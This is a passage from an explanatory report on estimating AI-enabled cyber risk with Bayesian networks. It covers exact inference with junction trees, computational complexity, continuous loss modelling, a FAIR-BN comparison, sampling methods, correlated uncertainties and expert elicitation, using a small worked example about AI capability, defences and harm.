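Observing harm links AI capability and defences. Given harm, the probability that the AI is capable is 0.641. It rises to 0.682 if we also learn that the defences were strong, and falls to 0.632 if we learn that they were weak.

We can see why by using odds. Before we observe the harm, the odds of a capable AI are 3 to 7. An attack is 0.25 / 0.06, or about 4.2, times as likely to succeed with a capable AI as with a less capable one, so observing a success multiplies the odds by about 4.2. The ratio is 0.10 / 0.02 = 5 against strong defences and 0.40 / 0.10 = 4 against weak ones. Weak defences partly explain the attack's success, so the success is weaker evidence of a capable AI, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

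The effect is small here, and slightly different numbers would remove it. If a less capable AI had a 2.5% chance of success against strong defences, instead of 2%, a capable AI would be 4 times as likely to succeed as a less capable one whatever the defences. Once harm had occurred, learning about the defences would then not change the probability that the AI was capable. Observing a common effect usually makes its causes dependent, but the numbers in the table determine how strongly and in which direction.

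An investigator would learn far more from the old evaluation. Given that harm has occurred, the probability that the AI was capable is 0.18 if it had failed its test and 0.89 if it had passed.

### The junction tree

Variable elimination answers one question at a time, so an analyst who wants updated probabilities for every node has to run it once per node and repeat those runs whenever new evidence comes in. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988), in *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures*, found a way to update all the nodes together. They developed it for MUNIN, a medical expert system whose network had 25 nodes, according to *Notes on Lauritzen & Spiegelhalter 1988* (Stanton and Ellingworth, 2020).

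Their method first converts the network into another diagram, called a junction tree. The conversion starts by linking any two parents of the same child and then removing the arrowheads. In the example, this links C and D, which must be in the same group as S because the table for S involves all three.

The next step is to triangulate, which means adding links until every loop of four or more nodes has a shortcut across it. The example has no such loop, but the network that Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter used as an illustration does. *A Comparison of Lauritzen-Spiegelhalter, Hugin, and Shenoy-Shafer Architectures for Computing Marginals* (Lepar and Shenoy, 2013) works through it. In that network, smoking can cause lung cancer and bronchitis, and lung cancer feeds into a node for "tuberculosis or lung cancer". That node and bronchitis can both cause shortness of breath, so the first step links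 them. This creates a loop of four nodes (smoking, lung cancer, the combined node and bronchitis), and a link between lung cancer and bronchitis provides the shortcut. The link is needed because summing out smoking leaves a table that includes both diseases, and some group has to hold that table.

Next, we find the cliques, which are groups of nodes that are all linked to each other and to which no other node can be added without breaking that rule. In the example they are {C, D, S}, {C, E} and {S, H}. We then join the cliques into a tree so that any node that appears in two cliques also appears in every clique between them. Here {C, D, S} goes in the middle, sharing C with {C, E} and S with {S, H}. Finally, we assign each original table to a clique that contains all of that table's nodes.

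The computer can then pass messages, which are small tables over the nodes that two neighbouring cliques share. It passes them inward to one chosen clique, here {C, D, S}, and then back out. Suppose the AI has passed its evaluation. The message from {C, E} is 0.9 for a capable AI and 0.2 for a less capable one. The message from {S, H} is 1 for both values of S, because nobody has observed whether harm occurred. Multiplying both messages into the table for {C, D, S} gives entries that add up to 0.41, the probability of a pass.

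In the outward pass, the message to {S, H} is 0.0759 for a successful attack and 0.3341 for a failed one. Multiplying 0.0759 by one half and dividing by 0.41 gives 0.0926, the same probability of harm as before. The message to {C, E} is 0.27 for a capable AI and 0.14 for one that is not, so the probability that the AI is capable is 0.27 / 0.41 = 0.659.

The 0.27 and 0.14 already include the evaluation result, which came from {C, E}. Multiplying them again by 0.9 and 0.2 would count that result twice and put the probability of a capable AI at 0.90. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter avoid this by dividing a clique's table by each inward message after the clique sends it. The commercial program Hugin stores the message between the two cliques and divides the returning message by it. A third version, by Shenoy and Shafer, needs no division, because each message leaves out whatever came from the clique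 that will receive it. Lepar and Shenoy found that this version was faster on average than Hugin's, which many people had assumed was the fastest.

After the outward pass, each clique holds the probability of every combination of its nodes' values, given the evidence. An analyst can find the probability of any node from a clique that contains it. The outward pass takes about as long as the inward one, so computing the probabilities of all the nodes takes only twice as long as computing the probability of one, as Zhang and Poole note.

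Because exact answers take so little computation, the analyst can also try out evidence she doesn't have yet. Stanton and Ellingworth list this as an intended use, since it shows which observation would have the most effect. In the example, the probability of harm would be 9.5% if she found that defences were weak and 2.2% if they were strong. Evaluating the AI would instead put it at 9.3% or 3.5%, depending on the result. If she could do only one, she would learn slightly more about the risk of harm by inspecting the defences than by testing the AI.

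Variable elimination remains useful for single questions because it can skip any node that doesn't affect the answer, such as E above, while a junction tree has to include every node. Zhang and Poole tried to build junction trees for two medical diagnosis networks, with 364 and 421 nodes, but their computer ran out of memory. They then extended variable elimination to use the structure of noisy-OR tables, which split into one small piece per parent. This version could answer almost all of their random queries with up to 20 observations.

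### What makes a network expensive

The amount of computation depends much more on the size of the largest clique than on the number of nodes. The usual measure is treewidth, which is the number of nodes in the largest clique minus one, using the triangulation that makes that clique as small as possible. The example has a treewidth of 2. With yes/no nodes, a clique of k nodes needs a table with 2^k entries, so each extra node doubles the table. If the clique sizes stay the same, the total computation grows only in proportion to the number of cliques.

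A chain in which each event depends only on the previous one has a treewidth of 1, whatever its length. A chain of 100 yes/no events needs 99 tables of four entries each, while enumeration would go through about 10^30 combinations. At the other extreme, if 30 yes/no events are all linked to each other, they form a single clique whose table has over a billion entries.

An attack path with shared causes is much closer to the chain. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and each depends on the step before it and on three shared causes, such as AI capability, the attacker's skill and the target's defences. Each clique contains the three causes and two neighbouring steps, so its table has 32 entries. Splitting the attack into a hundred steps would add tables of the same size. The same applies to a network that repeats the same structure for each year, if only a few quantities carry over from one year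 to the next.

Eliminating variables in a bad order can lose this advantage. If 20 steps depend only on AI capability, summing out the steps one at a time requires only tiny tables, but summing out capability first would create a table over all 20 steps, with more than a million entries. Finding the best order is hard, but simple rules usually do well. Zhang and Poole remove whichever node would require the fewest new links among its neighbours.

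No known method computes exact answers quickly for every network. Gregory Cooper proved in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks* (1990) that exact inference is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. For example, a network can represent a logic puzzle that asks whether some combination of true and false statements meets a list of conditions. Each statement becomes a root with probability 0.5, each condition becomes an AND or OR gate, and a final node represents "all the conditions hold". The probability that the final node is true is the share of combinations that solve the puzzle. A method that could compute this probability quickly for every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

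Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. A puzzle with 50 statements gives a probability of about one in 10^15 if it has one solution and zero if it has none. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two would tell these cases apart, so computing one is at least as hard as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution. According to the textbook section *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, even guaranteeing an absolute error just under 0.5 is NP-hard in general, although always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5.

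These results describe the worst case. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* explains that Cooper's result applies when there is no restriction on the type of network or on which nodes count as evidence. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, point out that the hardness result for approximation covers networks with probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. If all probabilities stay above some fixed level, efficient approximation is possible, according to Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities*. They add that finding the single most likely explanation of the evidence remains hard even then. (In the example, the most likely explanation of harm is a capable AI that passed its evaluation and faced weak defences, with a probability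 of 46%.) AI risk networks often don't keep all probabilities above a fixed level, because AND and OR gates fill their tables with zeros and ones.

Low treewidth is a more reliable way to keep exact inference efficient. *Conditional Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Probabilistic Inference* (Kwisthout and Bodlaender, 2009) reports that the most efficient algorithms known at the time all took time exponential in treewidth. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, which they later wrote with van der Gaag, shows that no method that accepts every network can be efficient when treewidth is large. The proof assumes that the hardest logic puzzles take exponential time, which most computer scientists believe.

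Exact inference is likely to be practical for an AI risk network with a few dozen yes/no nodes. An ordinary laptop can store a table with 2^25 entries, or about 34 million, which allows a treewidth of roughly 24. The number of probabilities that experts can supply is a much tighter limit. Computation becomes difficult when the nodes are quantities with many possible values.

### Losses and other continuous quantities

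An amount of money can take too many values for a table to hold its probabilities exactly. Exact inference is still possible in one special case, the linear-Gaussian network. Given its parents' values, each node in this network follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a fixed spread and an average equal to a weighted sum of those values plus a constant. All the nodes together then follow a joint normal distribution, so inference can be done with matrix algebra.

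Losses don't fit a bell curve, since they can't be negative and a few are enormous, but their logarithms sometimes do. Taking logarithms also turns a product into a sum. The attackers in the previous section made 200 attempts a year, with a 6% success rate and a loss of $2 million per success. Suppose these figures are medians, and their base-10 logarithms have standard deviations of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. The logarithm of the expected annual loss then has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.4²), or about 0.54. The median expected annual loss is still $24 million, but the mean is about $52 million and there is a 5% chance that it exceeds $185 million.

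We can also use this network to estimate the three factors from the annual loss. Suppose that loss turns out to be $185 million. On a log scale, the increase over the median divides among the factors in proportion to their variances, so the estimate of the most uncertain factor changes the most. The best estimate of the loss per success triples to about $6.2 million, while the estimated number of attempts rises to about 380 and the estimated success rate to about 8%.

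The method quickly becomes impractical or unusable outside its special case. It can't handle a yes/no event, such as a successful attack, that depends on a continuous quantity, such as the attacker's skill. It does allow a continuous node to have yes/no parents, but with ten of them the answer can be a mixture of 1,024 bell curves. Adding up the losses from several attacks is also difficult, because taking logarithms simplifies products but not sums.

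The usual alternative, called discretisation, is to cut the range into intervals and treat each one as an ordinary state, so that tables and junction trees can be used. The errors can be large if the modeller chooses the intervals in advance. Suppose the loss from an attack is below $1 million with probability 0.70, between $1 million and $10 million with probability 0.25, and between $10 million and $100 million with probability 0.05. If the program spreads losses evenly within each interval, the average loss is about $4.5 million. But within each interval, smaller losses are usually more common than larger ones. If the true averages within the three intervals are $0.4 million, $3 million and $25 million, the overall average is $2.3 million, about half the program's answer.

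Narrower intervals reduce the error but make the probability tables much larger. A node with three parents needs a table of 10,000 entries if all four quantities have ten intervals, and 100 million if they have a hundred. Fixed intervals can also be too wide where detail is needed. If new evidence shows that the loss was below $1 million, all the probability falls into one interval, and the network can't distinguish between losses within it.

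*Inference in Hybrid Bayesian Networks Using Dynamic Discretization* (2007), by Martin Neil, Manesh Tailor and David Marquez, describes a method for setting the intervals automatically. The method starts with a few wide intervals, runs the junction tree algorithm, and estimates how much error each interval contributes. It then splits the intervals with the largest errors, merges neighbours that contribute almost none, and repeats until the answer barely changes. It does this again whenever the evidence changes, so the narrow intervals cover the range where most of the probability now lies. In the example above, if the top interval is split at $30 million and four-fifths of its probability lies below the split, its contribution to the average falls from $2.75 million to $1.45 million, closer to the true $1.25 million.

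The result is still an approximation, although repeated runs give the same answer. It also depends on the range the modeller allows. If she sets the maximum loss at $100 million, splitting that range more finely will not show the chance of a billion-dollar loss.

### A comparison on a standard cyber-risk formula

*A Bayesian Network Approach for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (Wang, Neil and Fenton, 2019) tested a network of this kind on FAIR, the method that companies use to express cyber risk in money. FAIR multiplies the frequency of attacks on a target by the probability that an attack overcomes its defences. This gives an average number of loss events, from which the model derives a distribution for the actual number. It then adds up the losses from those events. Some events also cause secondary losses, such as damage to the company's reputation.

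The adding up needs care, because each event has its own loss. Suppose a company suffers two attacks, and each costs $1 million or $3 million with equal probability. The total is $6 million only if both are expensive, which has a probability of 0.25. Multiplying a single random loss by two would give $6 million half the time. The network, which Wang and colleagues call FAIR-BN, avoids this error by working out the distribution of the total for one event, two events, three events and so on, and then weighting each by the probability of that many events:

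P(total loss = x) = Σ P(n events) × P(n losses add up to x)

where the sign Σ means "add over all values of n".

They compared FAIR-BN with an existing spreadsheet tool for FAIR. To save time, the tool relies on stored simulation results and fills the gaps between them by interpolation. It also accepts only triangular distributions, which an expert specifies with a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. As the yardstick, they ran a plain Monte Carlo simulation with a million draws for each test. They measured the distance from it with J divergence, which is zero for identical distributions p and q and grows as they differ:

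J(p, q) = ∫ p ln(p/q) dx + ∫ q ln(q/p) dx

| Test inputs | Number of tests | Spreadsheet tool: average distance | FAIR-BN: average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular, direct losses only | 7 | 0.0236 | 0.0230 |
| Triangular, direct and secondary losses | 5 | 0.0284 | 0.0160 |
| Number of events has a long upper tail | 3 | 0.6066 | 0.0103 |
| Other distributions | 4 | 0.2227 | 0.0354 |
| Fixed number of events | 7 | 0.0768 | 0.0183 |

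The spreadsheet tool did badly when there was a small chance of very many attacks. In one of these tests, the loss exceeded 1% of the time was 42,892 in the simulation, 43,254 in FAIR-BN (less than 1% too high) and 29,705 in the spreadsheet tool (31% too low). All three had nearly the same average loss, so an analyst who checked only the average would have missed the error. This is the most useful result in the comparison for AI risk, because much of the concern there is about rare and very large losses.

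FAIR-BN had no clear advantage over the tool in the seven tests that suited the tool, those with triangular inputs and direct losses only. In five of them, the tool's estimate of the loss exceeded 1% of the time was closer to the simulation result than FAIR-BN's. In one of those five, FAIR-BN's estimate was almost 7% too high, while the tool's was almost exactly right.

The comparison can't show that a Bayesian network is more accurate than Monte Carlo simulation, because the simulation was the standard for accuracy. The network wasn't faster either. Wang and colleagues report that the spreadsheet tool was quickest at adding up losses, and that FAIR-BN and the simulation both took longer than the tool when secondary losses were included. Neil and Fenton are also affiliated with Agena, which makes the software they used for FAIR-BN and supplied it free of charge.

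Their stronger argument for the network is that it is easier to extend. They replaced FAIR's single figure for vulnerability with a small network of three weaknesses and two security controls, each of which might fail, without changing the rest of the model. They ran every accuracy test forwards, from causes to losses, rather than entering an observed loss and working back to its causes. A network can work backwards using the tables it already has, but a plain forward simulation can't without extra work.

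## When does sampling replace exact calculation?

Sampling means generating a random case from the network's probabilities, recording the outcome, and repeating this thousands of times. The share of cases that end in serious harm estimates the probability of serious harm. Sampling is unnecessary for the five-node example, because variable elimination gives the exact answer in ten operations. It becomes useful when a network contains quantities that don't fit into tables.

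AI risk networks contain many continuous quantities, such as losses and uncertain probabilities. If an expert will only say that the 0.40 in the example's table for S lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6, that cell becomes a continuous quantity, and the example has ten such cells. A regulator may also want the whole distribution of losses, not a single probability. In their thresholds paper, Jackson and colleagues say an advantage of Bayesian networks is that a node can hold a plausible range instead of a single score, which avoids false precision. The calculation must then carry all those ranges through to the final answer, and Touzet and colleagues list this as the main use of Monte Carlo simulation.

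### Forward sampling

The simplest method starts at the roots and follows the arrows. For each node, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and compares it with the probability in the node's table. Suppose it draws 0.62 for C, which is above 0.3, so the AI in this case is less capable. It draws 0.41 for D, which is below 0.5, so defences are strong. A less capable AI passes its evaluation with probability 0.2, so a draw of 0.11 means that this one passes. An attack by a less capable AI against strong defences succeeds with probability 0.02, so a draw of 0.57 means that the attack fails and no harm follows, which completes the case. Max Henrion proposed this method in the 1980s and called it "logic sampling".

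If the true probability is p, the typical error after n independent draws, called the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The probability p of serious harm is 0.0585, so 10,000 draws give a standard error of about 0.0023. About 95% of runs will give an estimate within two standard errors of p, between 0.054 and 0.063. Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws, and another decimal place of precision takes a hundred times as many.

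The formula does not depend on the size or shape of the network. Cheng and Druzdzel (2011) note in *AIS-BN* that running time grows in proportion to the number of draws and hardly depends on how the nodes are connected. Forward sampling therefore still works on networks with high treewidth, which can make exact inference with a junction tree impractical.

Sampling can also handle continuous quantities. To simulate a year of attacks, the computer draws the number of successful attacks, draws a separate loss for each, and adds the losses, which was the step that logarithms couldn't simplify. After 10,000 simulated years, the analyst sorts the totals, and the 500th largest is an estimate of the loss exceeded in one year out of 20. Estimates are less accurate for rarer losses, because the loss exceeded in one year out of 1,000 depends on only the ten largest totals.

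### Entering evidence

Forward sampling cannot take account of an observation until it reaches the observed node. Rejection sampling, the crude solution, discards every case that disagrees with the evidence. If the AI has passed its evaluation, we keep about 4,100 of 10,000 cases (41%), and the standard error for the probability of harm is about 0.0045. If we know that serious harm has occurred, we keep fewer than 6%. With 20 observations that each match half the time, we would keep only about one case in a million.

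Likelihood weighting keeps every sampled case. It fixes each observed node at its observed value, draws the other nodes as before, and weights the case by the probability that the observed node would have taken that value. With several observations, the weight is the product of these probabilities, as *Context-Specific Likelihood Weighting* (2021) explains.

Suppose again that the AI has passed. In 10,000 draws, about 3,000 cases have a capable AI and a weight of 0.9, and 7,000 have a less capable one and a weight of 0.2. The weights add up to 2,700 and 1,400, so the estimated probability of a capable AI is 2,700 / 4,100, or 0.659, the exact answer from the previous section. But unequal weights mean that some draws count for much more than others. A common rule of thumb for what the draws are worth, the effective sample size, is

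(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here it comes to about 6,200, half as many again as rejection sampling keeps.

The gain shrinks when the evidence lies at the end of the chain. If we observe serious harm, the computer still draws the attack before it gets to H, and in 88% of cases the attack fails and the draw gets a weight of zero. The other 1,170 of 10,000 draws each get a weight of 0.5, so the effective sample size is 1,170, only twice what rejection would leave. Cheng and Druzdzel report that in much larger networks, too, sampling does well at prediction and often badly at diagnosis, especially when the evidence was unlikely to begin with. *Cutset Sampling with Likelihood Weighting* (2012) explains more generally that convergence can be slow when the distribution we draw from is very different from the one we want.

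### Gibbs sampling

Markov chain Monte Carlo generates each case by slightly changing the previous one instead of drawing it from scratch. The rules for these changes ensure that each possible case appears in proportion to its probability given the evidence. Gibbs sampling, for example, redraws one node at a time while holding the others fixed. Each redraw depends only on the values of the nodes in that node's Markov blanket, which are its parents, its children and its children's other parents.

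The investigator asks whether a capable AI was behind some serious harm. Harm requires a successful attack, so H and S both stay at "yes" throughout. The example starts with a less capable AI that passed its evaluation and faced weak defences.

1. Redraw C. The weight for a capable AI is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.108, and for a less capable one 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.014. So C becomes "capable" with probability 0.108 / 0.122, or 0.885. Say it does.
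2. Redraw D. The weights are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for strong defences and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for weak ones, which gives strong defences a probability of 0.2.
3. Redraw E. A capable AI passes with probability 0.9.
4. Record the case and go back to the first step.

Over many rounds, the share of cases with a capable AI approaches 0.641. The method discards no cases, but each case resembles the one before it, so 10,000 rounds give a less precise estimate than 10,000 independent draws from the same distribution would.

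The resemblance becomes a serious problem when one node nearly determines another. In *Stochastic Simulation of Bayesian Belief Networks*, Chin and Cooper (2013) tested a network of two nodes that agree with probability 0.999 and should each be "true" half the time. Once both nodes were true, they stayed true for about 500 rounds on average, so a short run could easily have estimated the probability of "true" as 1. If the nodes always agree, the chain never leaves its starting point. In *Prune Sampling*, Phillipson, Parie and Weikamp (2019) give an example in which every sample is the same although the true odds are even.

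Gibbs sampling works in the five-node example even though the table for H contains a zero. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (2020) explains that the sampler can reach every case if no probabilities are zero. That condition isn't strictly necessary. But if harm followed a successful attack with probability 0.999 instead of 0.5, and we had no evidence, the sampler could get stuck in cases with no successful attack and no harm. S would almost never change to "yes", because a success without harm is so unlikely, and H can't change to "yes" while S is "no". The sampler would stay in such cases for about 7,500 rounds on average. A run of 10,000 rounds would have roughly a one in four chance of containing no successful attack, and the analyst would then report a risk of zero when the right answer is 11.7%.

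This matters for attack models because AND and OR gates are deterministic. Chin and Cooper suggest merging nodes that determine each other and resampling them together. They also describe reversing arrows that point into observed nodes and updating the tables to match, so that forward sampling can start from the evidence. Phillipson and colleagues propose prune sampling, which randomly deletes table entries that the current case doesn't use. Entries with low probabilities are the most likely to be deleted. The method then picks the next case from those that remain possible, each with an equal chance. They prove that this always converges to the right answer, but listing the remaining cases takes a long time, and they found that standard methods still did better on large networks.

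### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and convergence checks

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is designed for continuous quantities, such as the uncertain probabilities in the tables. It treats the current set of values as the position of a ball on a surface that is low where values are probable and high where they are improbable. The computer gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a number of small steps, and proposes the place where it ends up as the next draw. If x is the position and v the push, the quantity that should stay constant along the path is

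energy = −ln(probability density at x) + v² / 2

Small steps only approximate the true path, so the energy drifts. The computer always accepts the new position if the energy has fallen, and otherwise accepts it with probability e^(−increase). A single path can cross most of the plausible range, so successive draws resemble each other much less than they do in Gibbs sampling.

Hamiltonian sampling needs the slope of the surface, and a yes/no node has none. Modellers therefore sum out the yes/no nodes exactly, using the methods of the previous section, and sample the rest. Near-determinism is a problem for this method too. If two quantities have a correlation of 0.999, their plausible values form a valley about 45 times as long as it is wide. The steps have to be short enough for the width, so it takes dozens of them to travel the length. Longer steps end up on the sides of the valley, and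 the computer rejects them.

Analysts can't confirm from a single chain that it has visited everywhere it should, so they usually run several from widely different starting points and compare them. The R-hat statistic is roughly the square root of the ratio of the total variance of all the draws to the average variance within each chain. It is close to 1 when the chains agree, and many analysts now want it below 1.01. They also check the effective sample size, which is the number of independent draws that would give an estimate as precise as the chain's.

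These checks can miss the failure described above. If four chains all start in states without harm and stay there, they agree perfectly. Starting two of them in states with harm would make the disagreement obvious, but choosing such starting points requires some idea of what the chains might miss.

An analyst who only wants to estimate losses from experts' ranges doesn't need a Markov chain. The cyberattack models of Murray and colleagues use plain forward sampling, starting at the root nodes and working down. Markov chains are more useful for working back from evidence, such as using a year's count of incidents to revise the estimated success rates.

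### Rare events

Plain sampling is very inefficient for rare events, including those that most worry people who study AI risk. If an event has a probability of 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 draws will contain it once on average, with a 37% chance of not containing it at all. Estimating the probability with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 occurrences, or about a million draws.

Importance sampling deliberately draws the rare event more often and corrects for this with weights. Let p(x) be the true probability of a case, q(x) the probability with which we actually draw it, and g(x) the quantity we want to average, here 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is

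(1/n) ∑ g(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Suppose an attack needs four independent steps, each with a success probability of 0.1, so that it works once in 10,000 tries. If we draw each step with probability 0.5 instead, the attack succeeds in one draw out of 16. We weight each success by (0.1 / 0.5)⁴ = 0.0016, so the estimate averages 0.0016 / 16 = 0.0001, the correct probability. About 1,500 of these draws give the same 10% error as a million plain ones.

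Likelihood weighting is a special case of this method, in which q uses the unobserved nodes' original probability tables. For a g that is never negative, the ideal q is proportional to g(x) times p(x) and would give zero error. Using it would require knowing the answer in advance, so in practice one tries to approximate it. Cheng and Druzdzel's program adjusts q using the draws so far. It starts by making all states of an observed node's parents equally likely and raising very small probabilities. Cheng and Druzdzel tested it on three large real networks with evidence as unlikely as 1 in 10⁴¹. In most cases it was at least a hundred times more precise than either likelihood weighting or an older adaptive method.

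A badly chosen q can give worse results than plain sampling. Suppose the attack above has a second route, through an insider, which also works once in 10,000 tries, and the analyst forgets to make it more common in q. In 1,500 draws there is an 86% chance that the insider route never succeeds. If it never does, the estimate will be about half the true risk, and the calculated standard error will be misleadingly small. Importance sampling can speed up the estimate for a disaster the analyst has thought of, but it is much less useful for finding others.

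### Chance and doubt

A simulation can produce a range of results for two reasons. One is chance, or aleatory uncertainty. Even if we knew every probability exactly, some years would have more successful attacks than others. The other is parameter uncertainty, a form of epistemic uncertainty, which arises because we don't know the probabilities exactly. Research can reduce parameter uncertainty but not the variation due to chance.

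Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year, and the success rate is either 2% or 10%, with even odds. The expected number of successes is 6. The variance of the number of successes splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance from chance + variance of the expected number
21.5 = 5.5 + 16

About three-quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about the success rate. If the rate were known to be 6%, the probability of a year without a successful attack would be 0.2%. Including the uncertainty raises that probability to nearly 7%, because such years are fairly common at a success rate of 2%.

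To separate parameter uncertainty from random variation between years, an analyst can use nested sampling, also called two-level Monte Carlo. An outer loop draws a set of parameters, perhaps 1,000 times. For each set, an inner loop simulates 1,000 years with those parameters held fixed. Each set produces its own loss curve, and the spread between the curves shows how much the results depend on parameter uncertainty. The engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (1996) ranked ways of treating uncertainty in levels, the highest of which produces a family of curves like this. Touzet and colleagues recommend aiming for the higher levels. Nested sampling takes a million simulated years instead of a thousand. An analyst who only wants the overall distribution can simulate one year per set of parameters, which mixes the two sources of uncertainty in the right proportions.

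Murray and colleagues use one sampling loop. In each draw, they pick a value for every parameter and then calculate the result without further randomness. They mention two-level sampling as a possible extension but left it out to keep the first version simple. In the example, each draw would return an expected number of successes, either 2 or 10. The procedure would never produce a year with no successes or a year with 15 or more, although the probability of 15 or more is nearly 4%.

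The methodology paper mentions two kinds of claim: the probability that annual damage exceeds some amount, and confidence that *expected* annual damage exceeds it. A single loop over parameters supports only the second. The two figures can differ greatly when a few huge losses dominate the total. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average and probably understate the total risk when the distribution has a fat tail, and they advise modelling such losses separately.

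### Doubts that stand or fall together

An analyst who wants only the expected loss doesn't need sampling if she believes her uncertainties about the factors are independent. She can multiply the factors' means, however wide or skewed the distributions are. The calculation requires means, but an expert's best guess is often the most likely value, which for a quantity like money lost can be well below the mean. Sampling would add the spread around the expected loss but wouldn't change the expected loss itself.

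The result depends on whether the uncertainties are independent. In an attack with ten steps, for example, each step might have a success probability of either 0.5 or 0.9. If the analyst considers the two values equally likely, the mean is 0.7.

| | Doubts independent | All ten stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.7¹⁰ | (0.5¹⁰ + 0.9¹⁰) / 2 |
| Chance that the attack succeeds | 0.028 | 0.175 |
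| Probability that its success rate is above 10% | 5.5% | 50% |

The mean and range for each step are the same in both columns, but the risk is six times higher when the doubts are shared. If the doubts are independent, a few of the ten steps nearly always have low values, which pull the product down. If they are shared, there is an even chance that every step has a probability of 0.9, in which case the attack succeeds 35% of the time.

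The arithmetic is the same as for a common cause in the second section, but the link can be harder to notice. Here the steps may depend on a mistake in the analyst's beliefs rather than on a fact about the world, such as whether the AI is capable. For example, she may have overestimated how well defenders monitor their networks and used that belief in all ten estimates. Simulation programs usually draw each parameter separately unless told otherwise, and doing so will give her the results in the left-hand column without any warning.

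In AI risk models, there is good reason to expect the errors in our estimates for different steps to be related. Jackson and colleagues point out in their paper on open problems that an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. If we have underestimated the AI at one step, we have probably underestimated it at the other.

Murray and colleagues deal with part of this in their cyberattack models by choosing one expert at random for each draw and taking all the parameters from that expert's answers. If one expert says 0.5 for every step and another says 0.9, this gives the correct 0.175, whereas choosing a new expert for each step would give 0.028. But the models fit distributions one step at a time, so the draws within each expert's answers are independent. If both experts were unsure whether the probability was 0.5 or 0.9, and had the same reason for doubt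 at every step, the result would be 0.028 again. The models fix the AI's benchmark score, which removes doubt about the score but not about how much a given score helps a real attacker. That doubt could well be common to most of the steps.

Like other shared causes, shared doubts can be modelled with a common parent, such as "benchmark scores overstate real-world ability", or an explicit correlation. Jackson and colleagues warn that this requires new numbers, which may be too uncertain to make the change worthwhile. That is a fair objection to a detailed table of correlations, but a simpler option is to run the model twice, once with independent doubts and once with fully shared ones. In the example, this would show that the answer lies between 3% and 17% for most plausible degrees of sharing, and that the missing information would be more valuable than refining any single step.

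### What more draws cannot fix

Sampling error is the easiest kind of error to reduce and report, since reducing it takes only more computer time. Readers may mistake a small standard error for a sign that the estimate is accurate.

Suppose the example network is right except that it gives the AI a 0.3 probability of being highly capable, when the true probability is 0.5. The true probability of serious harm is then 7.75%. With 10,000 draws, the analyst reports a 95% range of about 5.4% to 6.3%. With a million draws, the range narrows to between 5.80% and 5.90%. Neither range contains the true value, and the hundredfold increase in computation has only made the analyst more confident in a wrong estimate. Once the standard error is small compared with the spread from parameter uncertainty, she would do better to work on improving the inputs.

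## How are experts' judgements turned into probabilities?

Most of the numbers in an AI risk network come from judgement because there is too little data to calculate, for example, how often gangs with a particular AI model get ransomware into hospitals. Attackers hide their methods, victims often keep quiet, and few published reports show whether AI made a difference. Murray and colleagues write in their methodology paper that reports of AI incidents are too scarce for statistical analysis and that old incidents may be a poor guide to a new model. Some of the questions are also about models that nobody has built yet.

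Records are more useful for the baseline, the level of risk without useful AI. Murray and colleagues take baseline figures from historical rates and case studies where they can, then ask a specialist to review them. To test the review, they gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities with reasons for each, having falsified three of the probabilities and their reasons. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer and doesn't show how small an error he could detect.

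### Four procedures

Experts who are simply asked for numbers are known to give ranges that are too narrow, stay close to the first number they hear, and defer to whoever is most senior. Picking more eminent experts doesn't help much. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which publication records and years of experience were poor predictors of accuracy. Expert elicitation uses a fixed procedure to try to get better answers, and four such procedures are in common use.

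In a Delphi study, the experts answer alone, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and answer again, sometimes for several rounds. The organiser then combines the final answers. *Expert opinion in decision-making*, a 2026 systematic review, associates panels that meet in person with groupthink and deference to rank. Anonymity reduces both.

IDEA, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate, adds a conversation to Delphi. Experts answer alone, discuss their answers, and then privately answer a second time. They don't have to agree. The discussion lets them share evidence and find out whether they have understood the question in the same way, and the organiser combines the second answers with a formula. For each quantity, experts give four numbers:

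1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. their best estimate
4. their confidence, between 50% and 100%, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values.

Asking experts for the extremes first discourages them from settling on a best guess and adding a small margin on either side. Jiang and colleagues report that the protocol recommends 10 to 20 experts.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, also starts with private answers, but the group must then negotiate a single distribution. According to *Dietary reference values for sodium*, from the European Food Safety Authority, the group tries to express what an impartial expert would reasonably believe after hearing everybody's judgements and reasons. This lets the group give less weight to a bad argument, which an averaging formula can't do, but persuasive people may have too much influence.

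Roger Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, makes experts earn their influence. Besides the questions of interest, they answer "seed" questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. For each question, an expert typically gives three values: one that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. If she judges uncertainty well, about nine in ten true answers should fall between her outer values. Suppose that four out of ten fall outside. An expert whose ranges were right would do that badly only about 1.3% of the time, so she gets a low score for statistical accuracy. (The actual test also checks how the answers fall on either side of her middle value.)

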